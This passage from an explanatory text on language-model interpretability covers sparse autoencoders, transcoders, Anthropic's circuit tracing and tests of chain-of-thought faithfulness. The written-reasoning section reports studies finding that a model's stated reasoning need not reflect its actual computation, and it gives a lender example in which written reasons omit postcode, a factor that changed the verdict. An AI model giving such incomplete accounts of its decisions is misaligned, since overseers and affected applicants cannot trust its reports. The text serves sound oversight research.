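$$\mathbf{z} = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

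Training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term makes the sum resemble the original activations, and the second keeps most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ at zero. The language model itself doesn't change. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is the strength of one feature, and researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Madsen and colleagues mention a well-known example from 2024, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

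A name based on examples is a guess, and interventions can test it. Suppose feature $i$ seems to represent debt, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, changes the feature's strength from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, and continues the computation with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (z_i' - z_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If setting the direction's strength to zero makes words about debt less likely, the direction affects the output. A probe, which is a classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations, can't establish this, because it can succeed even if the language model never uses that information. But the intervention doesn't show that the direction's name describes it completely, or that the model would normally treat the direction as a unit.

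Sparse features don't necessarily give short explanations. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier method by Marks and others needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour, compared with nine connections in the circuit for quotation marks.

Korznikov and others (2026), as summarised by Madsen and colleagues, raise a more serious criticism. Random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on two common tests, one of which edits features to change the output. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also found different sets of features. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence that training discovered the network's own features. Saliency maps that look the same for a randomised network have the same problem. The features may still be useful for steering or finding leads, but claims about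 how the model works need stronger tests.

### Anthropic's replacement model

A sparse autoencoder rewrites what the network has computed at one point. A transcoder copies a step of the computation. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. A transcoder receives the MLP's input $\mathbf{x}$ and learns to reproduce its output through a sparse set of features. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to biology, writes the loss as

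$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the transcoder's output. This is the formula for fitting a mimic, with one component of the network in place of the whole black box. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and readability, on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

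In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used transcoders to build what they call a replacement model. They replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and kept the original attention. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the work, the largest version predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts.

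With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, agreement by chance would be far below 50%. But errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token matched independently half the time, ten in a row would match about once in 1,000 attempts. Real matches probably cluster on easily predicted tokens, but the two models would still soon produce different texts.

To explain a single prompt, the researchers use a local version that corrects these errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

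1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation values and MLP outputs.
2. Run the transcoder on the same activations and subtract its outputs from the MLP outputs. The difference is the error.
3. Build a version of the model that uses the transcoder, keeps the recorded attention and normalisation fixed, and adds the error back at each layer.
4. Trace how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph.

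The local version matches the original exactly on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the transcoder is accurate. If an MLP outputs 2.0 and the transcoder 1.7, the correction is 0.3. A transcoder that always outputs zero would get a correction of 2.0 and match just as well. Readers therefore need to know how much of the explanation runs through the corrections. The open-source program circuit-tracer, described in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lets them check this by including the corrections as separate points in the graph. It also lets users set features to new values and see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

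Neither version quite meets the definition of a global mimic. The full replacement model is meant for any prompt and learns from the black box, though from its internal steps rather than its final outputs. But it agrees with the original only half the time, keeps the original's attention and is far too large to read as a whole. For comparison, the transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. The local version is exact but covers only one prompt, so it is closer to a local surrogate. Gao and colleagues add that the method doesn't fully explain attention patterns and its general connections between features are too noisy to read without tracing a particular prompt.

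A mimic that copies a network's internal steps should be more faithful than one that copies only its outputs, but a cross-layer transcoder can still misrepresent how the network reaches an answer. Suppose a network asked about the currency used in Lyon first works out "France" and then "euro". A transcoder feature that detects "Lyon" in an early layer could write "euro" directly into a late one. The output would be right, but the explanation would leave out the step of identifying France. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* found this kind of shortcut in an artificial network whose workings were known. It also found that the sparsity penalty can encourage the shortcut, presumably because skipping a step takes fewer active features. The evidence from real language models is preliminary and comes from cases where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders gave sharply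 different accounts of the same behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tried something closer to a global mimic. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The training objective favored accurate predictions even when part of the computation ran in one network and part in the other. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the dense network, which became much more likely to output a single mark where a double one was correct. A second test, about when a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect. The experiment covered only four-layer networks and two hand-picked examples, but it tested the mimic's explanation on the black box itself, which cannot be done by checking whether the two networks' outputs agree.

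### Written reasoning

Many language models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. As an explanation, a chain of thought is in plain language, needs no extra tools and comes from the deployed model.

The written steps can affect the answer because the network takes them as input when it produces the following tokens. An explanation requested after the answer can't affect that answer. But information can also travel from the question to the answer through the network's activations without passing through the written steps. Madsen and colleagues cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 to support the claim that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect its actual computation. They argue that ordinary training doesn't tie the explanation to the computation.

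Interventions can also test whether a language model's written reasons leave out a factor that affected its answer. Suppose a lender asks a model to assess 100 applicants with written reasons, then resubmits each application with only the postcode changed. The verdict changes for 20 applicants, and the written reasons mention postcode for only 5 of them. The reasons for the other 15 omit a factor that affected the verdict. Because language models usually pick tokens partly at random, the lender would need to repeat each query to be sure that the postcode caused the change.

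Another test is to edit the written reasoning. If the lender changes "a debt of 16,000" to "a debt of 6,000" and the verdict stays the same, the verdict probably didn't depend on that step. If the verdict changes, the step matters, but the reasoning may still leave out other influences.

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is hard to classify. If ante-hoc means produced before the decision, the reasoning qualifies because it precedes the answer. If ante-hoc means built in during training, the classification depends on what counts as building an explanation in. The model learned to write its reasons during training, but nothing guarantees that they are the real ones. Sokol and Vogt's distinction doesn't settle the matter either. The reasoning comes from the same model as the answer, which would make it endogenous, yet it can be false. A chain of thought is therefore best treated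 as a hypothesis about the model, which needs testing as much as a mimic's rules do.

### Can anyone replace the black box?

Rudin's advice to use interpretable models depends on finding one that is about as accurate as the black box. That looks achievable for sorting texts into a few classes, although the concepts in Sun and colleagues' model may not mean quite what their names suggest. No comparable model exists for writing text. Gao and colleagues' circuits are readable in detail, but only in small models on simple tasks. Steerling is a usable size, but only its last step is readable, and many of its concepts have no names.

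The advice is easier to follow for a particular decision. A lender, for example, can let a scorecard decide who gets credit and use a language model only to draft the letter, copying the reasons from the items on which the applicant lost points. If applications include free text, a language model can extract facts such as "has a permanent job" for the scorecard to use. The language model is still a black box, but its mistakes appear as wrong facts that an employee or the applicant can correct.

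This doesn't work when the text itself is the high-stakes product, as with medical advice or software that controls a machine. An organisation can then have people or other programs check the text, whatever process produced it. If it can't check the text well enough, it must either do without the model or rely on explanations that cover only part of how the model works.
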